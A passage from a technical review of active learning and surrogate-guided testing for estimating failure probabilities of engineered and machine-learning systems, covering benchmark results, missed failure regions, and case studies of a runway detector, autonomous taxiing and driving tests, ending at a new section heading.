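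Every method used 999 pass/fail runs and the same Gaussian process. Moss and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds. The table gives the error in the estimated failure probability as a percentage of the true value.

| Choice of tests | Ellipse | Two squares | Three regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian safety validation | 0.67% | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| Uniform random | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
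| Latin hypercube | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| Sobol sequence | 51% | 27% | 0.79% |
| Grid | 58% | 26% | 0.28% |

On the ellipse problem, the guided method's error was about a fortieth of the error from uniform sampling. On the three-region problem, a plain grid was nearly as accurate as the guided method, and both errors were too small to matter in practice.

The operating distribution explains most of this difference. Integrating the published formulas for the ellipse problem gives a failure probability of roughly 1 in 23 million, and the most likely failure lies about 5.5 standard deviations from the most likely input. At that distance, moving the failure boundary a tenth of a standard deviation closer raises the failure probability by about 75%. An even spread of 999 tests leaves gaps of a third to a half of a standard deviation, so the surrogate can't locate the boundary precisely enough to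 estimate the failure probability well. A guided method can put many of its tests on the short stretch of boundary that accounts for most of that probability.

In the three-region problem, some failures lie close to a peak of the operating distribution, so failures are common. A long stretch of the boundary contributes to the result, and small errors in its position have little effect. An evenly spread design therefore suits this problem well.

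The table is not good evidence that random tests are better than evenly spaced ones, even though uniform sampling beat all three even designs on two problems. So few tests fall near the important stretch of boundary that the error depends on where one or two of them land. The Sobol sequence and the grid are deterministic, so their results can't be averaged over seeds, and three seeds are very few for the other methods.

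Moss and colleagues also compared their method with plain random sampling from the operating distribution, without a surrogate. On the ellipse problem, random sampling produced no estimate in 252,500 runs. The failure rate is 1 in 23 million, so that many runs have only about a 1% chance of including a failure. Their own method's estimate settled after roughly 100 runs on the ellipse and two-squares problems, and within 1,000 on the three-region problem.

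#### Which rule produced the gain

Moss and colleagues also ran their three rules separately and together on the two-squares problem, with 90 runs and five seeds. Exploration alone was nearly as accurate as all three rules together, while boundary refinement alone was off by 94%.

Adding boundary refinement to exploration raised the error from 4.4% to 18%, and adding failure region sampling raised it to 10%, but oddly, adding both lowered it to 3.6%. Splitting 90 runs between two rules leaves only 45 for exploration, which could explain the rise, but the three-way split leaves only 30 and had a lower error. With five seeds, the difference between 3.6% and 4.4% could easily be chance.

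Moss and colleagues tested exploration alone, which favours likely inputs. Because they fixed the kernel settings, they could have listed all 90 of its inputs before the first run. Even so, these 90 tests gave a smaller error than 999 uniform random tests on the same problem. Much of this gain seems to come from testing likely inputs, which doesn't require learning from earlier results.

#### A system with random results

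Moss and colleagues also tested a system with one input and random results. An agent has to work out its position from noisy observations and then stop near a target, and the input is its starting position. They first defined failure as stopping in the wrong place or never stopping, which happens 15% of the time. Their method found more failures than random sampling from the operating distribution, but it estimated the failure probability only about as well.

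When only the cases where the agent never stops counted as failures, the failure probability fell to about 4 in 10,000. About 9% of the guided runs then failed, compared with 0.041% of the random ones, and the guided estimate was steadier with fewer runs. The reference value came from 100,000 random runs with about 41 failures, so its standard error is about 16%, which is low enough to show a large advantage but not a small one.

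### A benchmark of 39 strategies

Three invented problems can't show whether one method is good in general. Moustapha and colleagues compared 39 active learning strategies on 20 structural problems with 2 to 100 inputs. The failure probabilities ranged from 3% down to about 1 in 8 million. Each strategy combined a surrogate, an acquisition criterion, a stopping rule and a method for estimating the failure probability from the surrogate. They repeated almost every analysis 15 times, for a total of about 11,700 analyses. A strategy could use at most 130 runs on a two-input problem and 1,300 on the problem with 100 inputs.

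No strategy performed best on every problem. The best strategy overall used the U criterion and subset simulation, with a surrogate that combines a Gaussian process with polynomial chaos. Ordinary Gaussian processes, the most common choice in the field, did poorly on problems with 20 or more inputs. Nearly every method did worse when failures were extremely rare.

Moustapha and colleagues included two baselines without a surrogate, subset simulation and importance sampling. Both came last in the ranking by number of runs. They did better in the ranking by accuracy, but more than half of the active learning strategies still ranked above them.

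Plain random sampling wasn't one of the baselines, and it would have been impractical on most of these problems. For a failure probability of 1 in a million, subset simulation with the paper's settings takes between 5,000 and 6,000 runs, while random sampling takes about 100 million to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true value. Subset simulation is therefore the harder baseline to beat when failures are rare. When the system fails 3% of the time, random sampling reaches the same precision in about 3,100 runs, so a more efficient method can save far fewer runs.

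The accuracy criterion was lenient for rare failures. In the ranking by number of runs, a strategy qualified if its reliability index was within 5% of the true value. For the rarest failures in the benchmark, a 5% error in the index makes the estimated failure probability about four times too high or too low. A regulator that sets a fixed ceiling on failure probability might not accept an error that large.

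The benchmark also has no strategy that fits a surrogate to a Latin hypercube sample of the same size without adding further tests. Moustapha and colleagues conclude that a surrogate always helps, and their results support that for the problems they tried. But the results don't show how much of the saving comes from the surrogate and how much comes from choosing the tests adaptively.

When strategies failed badly, the surrogate was never the main cause. One of the hardest problems has four separate failure regions and a failure probability of about 8 in 10 million. Importance sampling centred on the most likely failure missed the other regions even when it used the real model, and a pool of ten million random inputs contained too few failures. Even a surrogate built from well-chosen runs can't correct for a weak estimation method.

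### Finding a single failure

In falsification, the tester wants to find one failure as quickly as possible. If a share f of the input space fails, uniform random search needs 1/f runs on average to find a failure, and about 3/f runs for a 95% chance of finding one. Guided search can save many runs only if f is small.

By that standard, random search easily solves all three of Moss and colleagues' invented problems. In their uniform samples, 34% of runs failed on the ellipse problem, 5.3% on the two-squares problem and 5.8% on the three-region problem, so random search would need about 3, 19 and 17 runs on average to find a failure. Guided testing raised the share of failing runs to between 46% and 59%, which is useful for collecting failures to study but hardly matters for finding the first one.

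In the ellipse problem, uniform search finds a failure in about three runs, while sampling from the operating distribution would take about 23 million. Spreading tests widely is therefore better when the goal is just to find a failure, though that failure may be too unlikely to matter in use.

Guided search has more to offer when failures are rare under any reasonable way of sampling, or when the input is a whole signal instead of a few numbers. For example, a tester might describe a car's throttle over 30 seconds by its value at ten moments, which gives ten inputs. *An active learning approach to the falsification of black box cyber-physical systems* (Bortolussi, 2017) adapted Gaussian process methods to signals like these and reported a considerable reduction in simulations on an industrial automotive benchmark. The value of such a reduction depends on how hard the requirement is to violate.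 If one signal in 20 violates it, random search is enough, but if only one in 10,000 does, random search needs about 30,000 simulations for a 95% chance of finding one.

### Random sampling or even spacing

Active learning can outperform random sampling just by spreading its tests more evenly, which a space-filling design would also do. A comparison with a space-filling design is therefore needed to determine whether adapting to earlier test results helps.

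Quindlen and colleagues didn't include a space-filling design, but their largest-standard-deviation rule is a rough substitute. On the noisy adaptive controller, their own rule had a mean error 35% below random sampling and 31% below the largest-standard-deviation rule, so the largest-standard-deviation rule was only about 6% better than random sampling. On the noisy autopilot, it was no better than random sampling. Nearly all of the gain on these two systems therefore came from using the predicted margins to find the boundary. A good Latin hypercube might have done better than the largest-standard-deviation rule, which wastes runs at the edges of the input space.

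The riser results suggest the opposite. Elsas and colleagues chose cases only by largest standard deviation, so the simulated loads could affect the choice only through the fitted kernel settings. They also wanted accurate values for every case, and for that goal, choosing cases in response to earlier results can at best halve the worst-case error. An evenly spread selection of 100 cases might have done about as well, but they didn't try one.

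Moss and colleagues compared their method for estimating failure probabilities with even spacing, and it performed much better on two of three problems. However, all of their evenly spaced designs covered the whole rectangle and ignored the operating distribution. The fairest comparison would be with a fixed design that uses the same surrogate but puts more tests where inputs are likely. None of these studies included such a design, and the success of exploration alone suggests that it would have removed much of the method's advantage.

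### Limits of the authors' own test problems

Researchers usually choose the problems on which they test their own methods, and these studies cover fewer systems than the number of experiments suggests. The same adaptive controller appears in all three papers by Quindlen and colleagues. Moss and colleagues modelled their ellipse problem on the failure region they had seen in the runway detector, so it is a reasonable preliminary test for work on that detector but not an independent test of the method.

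The failure regions in the invented problems are also easy to find. Even on the two-squares problem, about 53 of 999 uniform random tests hit a failure. Such problems can show how precisely a method traces a failure region it has found, but not how often it misses a small one, which Yeh investigated separately.

A contest with problems set by someone else is better evidence. Moustapha and colleagues entered their recommended approach blind in one organised by TNO, a Dutch research institute, and it was the most efficient entry on 24 of 27 problems. Some problems in their own benchmark had come from TNO's collection, so the contest wasn't entirely unfamiliar.

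Contests and controlled comparisons share a hard-to-remove bias toward fast systems. Scoring the methods requires knowing the right answer, which usually means running the system far more often than a tester could in practice. Quindlen and colleagues simulated the noisy adaptive controller repeatedly at each of 40,401 settings. If each run took three minutes, one pass over those settings would take 84 days. The comparisons therefore rely almost entirely on formulas and fast simulators, where a tester could simply run more random tests, and seldom include the slow systems for which active learning is meant.

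## How guided selection can miss failures

One advantage of fast test problems is that the researcher knows where every failure region is, and can therefore see when a method misses one. On a real system, the researcher can't tell whether the surrogate has missed a region.

### How an error stays hidden

Suppose the runway detector returns a safety margin and fails in two ranges of glide angle, one above about 6 degrees and the other between 1.8 and 2.2 degrees. The tester starts with runs at 1, 3, 5 and 7 degrees. The first three return +1 and the last returns −1, so the initial runs reveal the steep region but not the shallow one. With a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 2 degrees, a Gaussian process then predicts:

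| Glide angle | Predicted margin μ | Standard deviation s | U | Predicted chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 0.90 | 0.12 | 7.3 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 6 degrees | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 22% |

A rule that targets the failure boundary puts the next test close to 6 degrees. That test and later ones make the surrogate more accurate there. The rule places no tests near 2 degrees because the surrogate already predicts a pass there with high confidence. As a result, nothing corrects that prediction. Once the surrogate has located the steep boundary, U is high everywhere else and testing stops.

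The missed region can contribute far more to the failure probability than the region the tester found. Under the usual bell curve for glide angle, about one approach in a billion is steeper than 6 degrees, but 4.7% of approaches fall between 1.8 and 2.2 degrees. The tester would report a failure probability of one in a billion for a detector that fails about once in 21 approaches. A random sample of 63 approaches would have had a 95% chance of revealing the problem.

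### How often a search misses a region

Yeh measured how often guided testing misses a failure region as part of a comparison of ways to search for the best-scoring input, using eleven problems with 2 to 100 inputs. In each repetition, all methods shared the same starting runs, kind of Gaussian process, random pool for the final estimate and stopping rule. Some methods chose tests from the pool, as AK-MCS does. Most of the others searched the whole input space for the point with the highest density-weighted chance of a wrong prediction.

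Yeh set the hypotheses, methods and statistical tests about 33 hours before the first main experiment. Yeh recorded this plan internally with a timestamp, not in a public registry, and later made 13 dated amendments to it.

The main hypothesis, that a hybrid search would do better than the alternatives, failed. In the hybrid, a swarm of candidate points explores the input space, and gradient steps then improve the best ones. The hybrid won 6 accuracy comparisons with other searches that used the same score, lost 19 and showed no significant difference in 41. Against methods that used a pool, it won none, lost 21 and showed no significant difference in 23.

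A secondary hypothesis, also fixed before the main experiments, concerned systems with several failure regions. Yeh called a region unlearned if the final surrogate put its probability at less than half or more than twice the true value. Three of the problems, with 2 or 20 inputs, had four failure regions each. When choosing one test at a time, a gradient search restarted from many points left at least one region unlearned in 59 of 60 complete analyses. Yeh thinks most of the restarts ended at the same dominant failure. The plain swarm, a genetic algorithm and the AK-MCS pool left a region unlearned in only 9 of their 180 analyses combined.

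Yeh chose this definition of "unlearned" after pilot work with the same gradient search had shown the problem, which weakens the result slightly. But widening the limits to a third and three times the true value changed almost nothing. The gradient search's disadvantage largely disappeared when Yeh chose tests in batches of four or eight, because batching spreads the tests out.

Yeh's other findings about missed regions are exploratory, meaning that Yeh didn't specify the analyses before seeing the data. Of 1,660 analyses of systems with four failure regions, 198 ended with a region unlearned, and all 198 underestimated the failure probability. The estimate for each unlearned region was too low, so the total was bound to be too low unless the surrogate overestimated the other regions by enough to compensate. When Yeh chose tests one at a time on the problems with 2 or 20 inputs, the median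 estimate with an unlearned region was 67% of the true value, and the lowest was 6%. Four analyses with 100 inputs predicted no failures for a system that fails 3.5 times in 1,000.

In 181 of the 198 analyses, the budget ran out before the stopping rule was met, so the tester has some sign that something may be wrong. The other 17 met the rule, but their estimates were between 0.38 and 0.89 of the true value. The rule can't detect such errors, because a region that the surrogate confidently predicts to be safe adds almost nothing to the expected number of wrong predictions. Of the 487 analyses that met the rule, these 17 make up about 3.5%, which is the share of accepted estimates that came from analyses with an unlearned region. That rate applies to this mix of search methods on systems with four failure regions, and could be quite different elsewhere.

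### Why the best-scoring test can be a poor choice

Yeh also found that a search could get better at maximising the score but worse at estimating the failure probability. This finding is exploratory too, and comes from a truss with ten inputs that Yeh added after seeing the main results. The truss appears to have a single failure region. Each analysis used 200 runs, chosen one at a time after the initial set. Yeh replayed 25 rounds for each search and checked whether it had come close to the best score a much longer search could find.

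| Search | Rounds that came close to the best score | Median estimate divided by true value |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 96% | 0.31 |
| Hybrid of swarm and gradient steps | 88% | 0.73 |
| Restarted gradient search | 84% | 0.92 |
| AK-MCS pool | uses a different score | 1.01 |

The density weight is probably the cause. Along the failure boundary, the operating density is highest at the most likely failure, so a thorough search keeps returning to that point. More tests there don't lower the score, because U stays at zero on the predicted boundary. The three searches placed their tests at a median distance of 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations from the most likely failure, compared with 3.5 for the pool.

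Most failures aren't close to the most likely failure, because much more of the boundary lies further away. With ten inputs and a nearly flat boundary, a typical failure is about 3 standard deviations from the most likely one, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 are within 0.8 standard deviations. The searches therefore made the surrogate accurate where very few failures occur, and it still predicted that many failing inputs would pass.

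Yeh ran two follow-up checks. The first added one test to each saved surrogate from the truss analyses. For all five random starts, the test chosen from the pool corrected more of the false passes than the best-scoring input did. In the second, on seven other problems with a single failure region, methods whose tests lay further from the most likely failure gave higher estimates in 16 of 20 comparisons. Yeh planned both checks after noticing the pattern on the truss, and neither isolates the density weight as the cause.

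A small experiment by Yeh on a problem with four failure regions comes closer to isolating it. Four of five analyses met the stopping rule when Yeh chose tests from a pool by plain U. None did with the density-weighted score and the same kind of pool, and the median estimate fell to 89% of the true value. Yeh notes that missed regions could also explain this.

### Candidate pools and coverage checks

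Yeh recommends choosing tests from a random pool by default. This helps to avoid crowding them around the most likely failure, because the pool has few candidates right beside that failure and many further along the boundary. Using a pool requires no extra runs of the system and may save some. On a problem with four failure regions and 20 inputs, the Kriging believer with a pool met the stopping rule after about 200 runs, while the best search of the whole space typically reached the limit of 300 without meeting it. With 100 inputs, the figures were about 700 and 1,100. But meeting the rule doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, and pool methods produced 13 of the 17 underestimates that met it.

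Yeh therefore also recommends checking whether the tests cover all the failure regions, but didn't test how well such checks work. The results suggest that simply checking for a test near each region would miss many unlearned regions. On the 100-input problem, the restarted gradient search left a region unlearned in 14 of 20 analyses, but it failed to place any test near one of the regions in only one of the 20. The check would therefore have caught at most one of the 14.

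On a real system, the tester doesn't know how many failure regions there are. They can check how evenly the tests are spread, which needs no more runs, or run a fresh random sample. The smallest region in Yeh's 100-input problem accounts for 2.3 failures in 10,000 inputs. A random sample would need about 13,000 runs for a 95% chance of hitting it once, many times more than the guided analysis used. A fresh sample can catch a large missed region, such as the one at 2 degrees, with far fewer runs.

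### Mixing in random tests

Another remedy is to include some random tests throughout. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* draws most of each batch from a distribution that favours inputs that are likely in operation and may fail according to the surrogate. The rest are random tests from the operating distribution. In round n, the share of random tests is 0.3/n^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1. This share shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the total number of random tests grows without limit, so every failure region eventually gets a test.

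In the paper's main illustration, a system with two inputs has four failure regions, and the five initial runs missed three of them. By run 45, the surrogate had found all four. Random hits are unlikely to explain this, because only 0.2% of the inputs fail, and even 45 purely random tests would have had only about a 9% chance of hitting any failure region. The surrogate's uncertainty probably explains most of this success, because after five runs the surrogate still predicted a real chance of failure in untested areas. The paper doesn't compare the method with the same method without the random tests, so it isn't clear how much those tests helped.

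Including a few random tests takes up little of the testing, but it doesn't give much protection. If γ is ½, then 100 rounds of five tests include about 28 random ones, or 6% of the total. Those 28 tests have only a 25% chance of hitting a region that accounts for 1% of operation. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 random tests. Testers can work out how many random tests they need from the smallest region they would be unwilling to miss.

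### The wrong kernel

The detector example went wrong because its length scale of 2 degrees was too long for a failure region 0.4 degrees wide. With a length scale of 0.5 degrees, the same four runs give a 39% chance of failure at 2 degrees, so AK-MCS would have to test near there before stopping. The four runs aren't enough to tell which length scale is right, because the margin could drop below zero and recover between them.

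The tester could fit several surrogates with different kernels or length scales and test where they disagree. At 2 degrees, the two length scales give 39% and almost zero, so that would be an obvious place to test. Fitting more surrogates takes computing time but no runs of the system, and settling each disagreement takes one test. However, the surrogates all use the same data and can all be wrong together, like the resampled polynomials in Marelli and Sudret's method. There is also little evidence for this remedy, and Yeh, for example, used a single type of kernel throughout.

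Quindlen and colleagues found that refitting the length scales as results come in also helps, but refitting can't fix a kernel whose form doesn't match how the margin depends on the inputs. For example, a margin that depends only on the sum of 50 inputs changes quickly when they all rise together, but stays the same when one rises and another falls by the same amount. No set of length scales with one per input can describe that pattern.

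Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues (2026), in *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method*, tested a way to correct this. They fit a Gaussian process, find the directions in which its predictions change most, rotate the inputs to align the axes with those directions, and refit. They repeat this up to 50 times. On functions of 50 inputs that depend almost entirely on one combination of them, an ordinary Gaussian process fitted to 250 runs had a typical error of 14% of the output's range. Repeated rotation reduced the error to 3% without any new runs.

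The better surrogate also improved estimates of the failure probability. On a system with 100 inputs, Breaz and colleagues used the same sampling method with both surrogates, with about 1,000 runs each. The relative error was 56% with the ordinary Gaussian process and 18% with the rotated one. However, a poor first surrogate can lead to the wrong directions and bias everything that follows. Breaz and colleagues recommend a large enough initial set of runs, which they check by cross-validation.

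### Many inputs

When a system has many inputs, the surrogate can be wrong almost everywhere from the start. In *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, Gao and Karniadakis (2026) ran AK-MCS on a diffusion problem with 100 random inputs and a failure probability of about 1.4 in 10,000. AK-MCS met its stopping rule immediately after the 220 initial runs and predicted no failures.

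A likely reason is that the surrogate had learned little more than the average margin and how much margins vary. With 100 input variables, random points are all far apart, so the prediction at a new point falls back to the prior mean, which AK-MCS normally fits to the runs instead of fixing at zero. If margins are normally distributed, a failure probability of 1.4 in 10,000 puts the average margin 3.6 standard deviations above zero. Every untested point then has a U of about 3.6, well above the stopping threshold of 2. By the same reasoning, a surrogate that had learned only the average and spread of the margins could meet the stopping rule whenever the failure probability is below 2.3%.

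One remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions. Breaz and colleagues use their surrogate to find the few directions that matter near the failure boundary, then shift the sampling distribution towards failure along those directions. The surrogate only guides the sampling, and the final estimate counts real failures, reweighted to the operating distribution.

They compared their method with sequential importance sampling, which moves towards failure in stages without a surrogate. On the system with 100 inputs, their method took 978 runs on average, compared with 24,000 for sequential importance sampling. On a truss with ten inputs and a failure probability of one in 100 million, their method took 1,760 runs, compared with 25,000, and gave much less variable estimates. Another method that reduces dimensions needed only 350 runs on the truss, but its average estimate was 27% too low.

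These figures leave out some of the work, because Breaz and colleagues chose the numbers of runs per stage and in the initial set by trial and error. Both systems also have only one failure region. Breaz and colleagues warn that their sampling distribution, a single bell curve, could produce an underestimate when there are several regions, and that the method hardly explores the directions it discards. It could therefore easily miss a failure region along one of those directions.

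Gao and Karniadakis keep all 100 inputs and use surrogate-guided importance sampling. They train a neural network on 512 random runs and draw 10,000 candidates from a sampling distribution that starts as the operating distribution. In each round they run 70 of the candidates, retrain the network and move the sampling distribution towards the predicted failures. On the diffusion problem, the average estimate was within 3% of the true value.

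They report about 220 runs per analysis, the same as for AK-MCS. But they reused the same 512 initial runs in all 50 repetitions and counted only a fiftieth of them toward each. A tester doing one analysis would need about 720 runs. That is about a sixth of the 4,100 runs that the same importance sampling took without a surrogate, not a nineteenth as the reported figure implies. Because every repetition started from the same initial runs, their close agreement doesn't show what would happen after an unlucky initial set.

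### Neural networks with unreliable uncertainty

A neural network can also be confidently wrong because its reported uncertainty is too small. Suppose an ensemble of networks reports standard deviations half the size they should be. An input with a reported U of 2 then has a 16% chance of a wrong prediction instead of 2.3%. The tester would run too few tests on the inputs where the network is wrong, and would stop too early.

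Gao and Karniadakis avoid the problem by leaving uncertainty out of the selection rule. They favour candidates that are close to the predicted boundary and unlike earlier tests. The network computes a ten-number summary of each input before making its prediction, and they measure similarity by the distance between these summaries because distances between the original 100 inputs are less informative.

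To check whether the rule matters, they also chose tests at random from the same kind of candidates, with a similar or slightly larger number of runs. Random choice underestimated the failure probability by 22% on the diffusion problem and by 63% on a heat problem with 100 inputs, while the selection rule was off by 3% and 1%. So guided selection can work without an uncertainty estimate. They didn't try a well-calibrated ensemble, so the results don't show whether one would do better.

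The rule can still miss a failure region. If the network gives a failing input nearly the same summary as inputs that have already passed, the input looks familiar and safe, so the rule selects no tests in that region. Gao and Karniadakis also matched the number of components in their sampling distribution to the number of main failure regions in each problem. A tester would have to guess that number for a new system.

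## Trials on working systems

When engineers apply active learning to a real system, they usually can't check the estimated failure probability against the true one. They can still rely on the individual results, because how they choose a test doesn't affect whether the system fails it.

### The runway detector

Moss and colleagues ran the runway detector on 999 simulated approaches, and it missed the runway in 571 of them. The misses fell into several separate failure regions. The researchers used the fitted surrogate to estimate a failure probability of 0.0058, or about 1 in 172.

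The 571 misses don't depend on the surrogate being right. Each is an image that an engineer can open and study, and most come from approaches that are fairly likely in operation. But the method draws a third of its tests from predicted failure regions, so many of the misses must be near-duplicates, and the total overstates how many different failures it found.

Moss and colleagues also say that random sampling would have found only about 6 misses in 999 runs. They ran random sampling only on the invented problems, so they calculated this figure by multiplying 999 by the surrogate's estimate of the failure probability, 0.0058. The figure therefore assumes that the estimate is correct. If the true probability were 0.02, random sampling would find about 20 misses.

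The estimate is more credible because it settled after just over 400 runs and the tests covered the input space reasonably well. They scored 0.68 on a coverage measure where 1 is perfect, about the same as the Latin hypercubes in the invented problems. But an estimate can also settle when the surrogate has missed a failure region. Here, a missed region only a tenth of a degree wide and a tenth of a mile long, right beside the most likely approach, would account for about 0.6% of operation and double the failure probability.

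A new set of 500 random runs would have a 96% chance of hitting that region. Moss and colleagues don't report such a check, although each run needs only one simulated image.

The same 500 runs could also have shown whether the detector was good enough. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) proposes a way to certify detectors like this one and gives an illustrative limit of one missed runway in 10,000 approaches. The estimated failure probability of 0.0058 is 58 times that. A detector that just met the limit would have a 5% chance of missing at least once in 500 random runs, while one with the estimated failure probability would have a 95% chance. Random sampling would therefore probably have shown that the prototype fell short, in half as many runs. But it couldn't have provided a map of where the detector fails,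 which the engineers need in order to fix it.

The comparison with the limit is rough, because the limit applies to a whole approach, during which the aircraft takes many images, and each run tests only one. One miss may be harmless if the detector finds the runway in the next image, but a steep glide path that causes one miss will probably cause several in a row.

The detector might also behave differently with a real camera than with simulated images. Moss and colleagues suggest flying some of the safe approaches tested in simulation and comparing the results. This would check the simulator only on safe approaches, and many of the failures are on approaches that are unsafe to fly.

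### What became of the project

Xwing, a company that was converting a Cessna Caravan cargo plane to fly itself, funded the runway study and employed two of its authors. Moss and colleagues wrote that the work was "currently being used to supplement the FAA certification process", meaning that it was used alongside the usual procedures for aviation software, not in place of them. They don't report what the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thought of the evidence.

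The failure probability is one part of the scheme that Durand and colleagues propose. The applicant also keeps records of the training data and a separate test set that the developers never see. Because the detector doesn't operate the controls directly and conventional software checks its output, the illustrative limit for a missed runway is much looser than the one in a billion they give for losing the aircraft's heading.

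Xwing formally began the certification process for the Caravan in 2023, according to AIN's aviation news report *Joby Aviation Acquires Autonomous Flight Pioneer Xwing* (2024). Joby Aviation, which makes electric air taxis, bought Xwing in June 2024. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* describes how the Caravan flew in a US military exercise in July 2025 and landed itself at a base in Hawaii. Joby intends the autonomous flight system to work on other aircraft too, but AIN's *Joby Demonstrates Autonomous Flight Defense Exercise* (2025) reported that Joby still planned to certify its air taxi with a pilot.

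In September 2026 the Caravan crossed the United States in several stages, covering 3,199 miles. A safety pilot was on board but never touched the controls, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026). Ryan (2026), in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*, attributes the same figures to the company. In its announcement of the tour, *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026), Joby said the system had completed more than 400 flights and 800 automated hours. The announcement doesn't mention FAA certification of the system, or whether the aircraft uses the detector from the study.

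These flights are good evidence that the aircraft works in ordinary conditions, but they can't confirm a low failure probability. Joby doesn't report that the aircraft landed itself on all 400 flights without a detection failure. Even if it had, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be about 0.75% per landing, 75 times the illustrative limit. Showing that a detector meets the limit would take about 30,000 random approaches without a miss, or a surrogate that the regulator trusts.

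### Autonomous taxiing

He and Schumann, who work at NASA's Ames Research Center, tested a neural network that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line while it taxis. The network uses each image from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and how far its heading is off. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer.

This system is slow to test because the simulator has to play out each taxi down the runway in real time. A run takes about three minutes, so one simulator can complete at most 480 a day.

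He and Schumann used a NASA tool called SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI). It fits the dynamic trees of Taddy and colleagues to the runs so far and uses them to choose the next test. Its acquisition criterion adapts expected improvement, a rule from optimisation, to favour inputs near the predicted failure boundary. SYSAI then describes the boundary with a simple shape, such as an ellipse or a rectangle.

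The results feed into a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks conditions while the aircraft taxis. If the network in use isn't suited to the conditions, the monitor can switch to a second network or to a conventional fallback. The table shows some of the findings and the rules He and Schumann drew from them.

| Finding in simulation | Rule for the monitor |
|---|---|
| From some combinations of starting position and heading, the aircraft can stray more than 40 feet from the line | Start only from inside the fitted safe region |
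| Performance drops after 2 pm | Operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm |
| Dirt on certain parts of the lens defeats network 1, while network 2 is less sensitive to it | Switch to network 2 when dirt appears there |
| Network 2 makes large errors when the aircraft is far to the right | Use network 1 there |

The time-of-day finding is convincing because it has a visible cause. The developers had trained the network only on images from 9 am, and in the afternoon the aircraft casts a shadow on the runway. An engineer can confirm this by looking at the images, without trusting the surrogate. However, the monitor's rule allows taxiing for half an hour after performance starts to drop, and He and Schumann don't explain why.

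They did not compare SYSAI with random sampling. They write that it can cover the input space with a small number of runs, but they don't give the number. Durand and colleagues also say that SYSAI needs fewer samples than random sampling, again without figures. They add that the tester has to specify the possible shapes of the boundary in advance.

Some of the findings probably didn't need active learning. A tester could run 25 taxis at every half hour from 8 am to 4 pm, a total of 425 runs taking about 21 hours, and this would reveal a system that, in the words of He and Schumann, "effectively stops working" in the afternoon. Guided tests are more useful for the dirt patches and the starting positions, where two inputs interact and the boundary is a curve. But no comparison was made, so the number of runs they saved is unknown.

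The accuracy of the surrogate's boundary matters more when a monitor uses it. The monitor will let the aircraft start from unsafe positions if the fitted ellipse is too large, and will reject safe ones if it is too small. In operation, a failed taxi from inside the ellipse reveals that it is too large, but operators won't learn that it is too small unless they test positions outside it.

### Driving

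Road traffic is harder to describe with a few inputs. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 practitioners at a car company about testing automated driving. Two of the paper's four authors work at Volvo Cars. The practitioners listed their main problems and then commented on 17 research papers that the researchers had selected from 1,389. The 17 papers concern end-to-end systems, in which a neural network plans the driving directly from sensor data.

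The company already uses subset simulation, which moves towards failure in stages, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes small random changes to a scenario and keeps or rejects each change by a probability rule. One of the reviewed papers combines them in a method that learns from real traffic how cars follow one another, gives each simulated scenario a risk score, and generates steadily riskier scenarios to estimate the failure probability. These methods use earlier results to choose later tests, but they don't need a surrogate.

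AutoFuzz is the method in the review closest to active learning. It trains a neural network on the results so far and picks scenarios that the network predicts will cause new kinds of traffic violation. This suits falsification because it selects scenarios for predicted failure rather than for uncertainty. As Song and colleagues describe them, none of the 17 papers chooses scenarios by a surrogate's uncertainty. Their search covered only end-to-end driving, so it provides little evidence of how common such selection is elsewhere.

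#### Too many inputs

The practitioners said the number of inputs was a key limitation of the sampling methods they use, and that even simple scenarios have many. If a car cuts in ahead of the car under test, the tester has to set both speeds, the gap, the duration of the lane change, how hard the other car brakes and how slippery the road is. Two more cars, each with a position, a speed and a braking rate, bring the total to 12 inputs. A grid with five values for each input would have about 244 million scenarios.

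Random sampling is unaffected by the number of inputs, but a surrogate has to learn how the safety margin depends on all 12.

The operating distribution also becomes harder to specify. In real traffic, fast cars usually leave longer gaps. If a tester draws speed and gap independently, many scenarios will have cars travelling a metre apart at motorway speed. A guided search will readily find failures in these scenarios, which hardly ever occur on a real road. The practitioners repeatedly raised this kind of objection and generally preferred methods that learn scenarios from real data or allow only plausible ones.

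Two of the reviewed methods shrink the search space rather than improve the search itself. EpiTESTER temporarily fixes the less important inputs to focus the search on the rest, and the practitioners found it highly useful. Like other methods that discard dimensions, it may miss a failure that depends on a fixed input.

CCTest calculates the hardest situation that a car could physically handle. For example, a car at 20 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 33 metres to stop. No driver could stop for an obstacle 30 metres ahead by braking alone, and almost any system should stop for one at 100 metres. The informative tests are between these distances, starting just above 33 metres. This calculation locates the boundary without a surrogate or any test runs, but only for a perfect driver. Testers still have to measure how far the real system falls short of that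 limit.

#### Obstacles to adoption

Active learning also requires a simulator that can run whatever scenario the rule selects. The practitioners said their infrastructure doesn't yet support this on a large scale, because many of their scenarios are recordings they can't freely modify. They could still use the recordings as a candidate pool, as AK-MCS does with its random sample, but the rule could then select only scenarios that had already been recorded.

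These testers may have more pressing needs than more efficient test selection. When five of them rated each problem on the list out of 5, the credibility of simulators scored 4.2 and the endless number of possible scenarios scored 3.2. Two questions about end-to-end systems, including how to argue that testing is complete, scored highest at 4.4. Five people at one company are a small sample, but the order makes sense, because finding failures with fewer runs helps little if nobody knows whether the simulated failures are real.

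Song and colleagues collected opinions and didn't measure how many runs any method saved. The practitioners asked for a common framework for comparing the methods.

### Neural networks and language models

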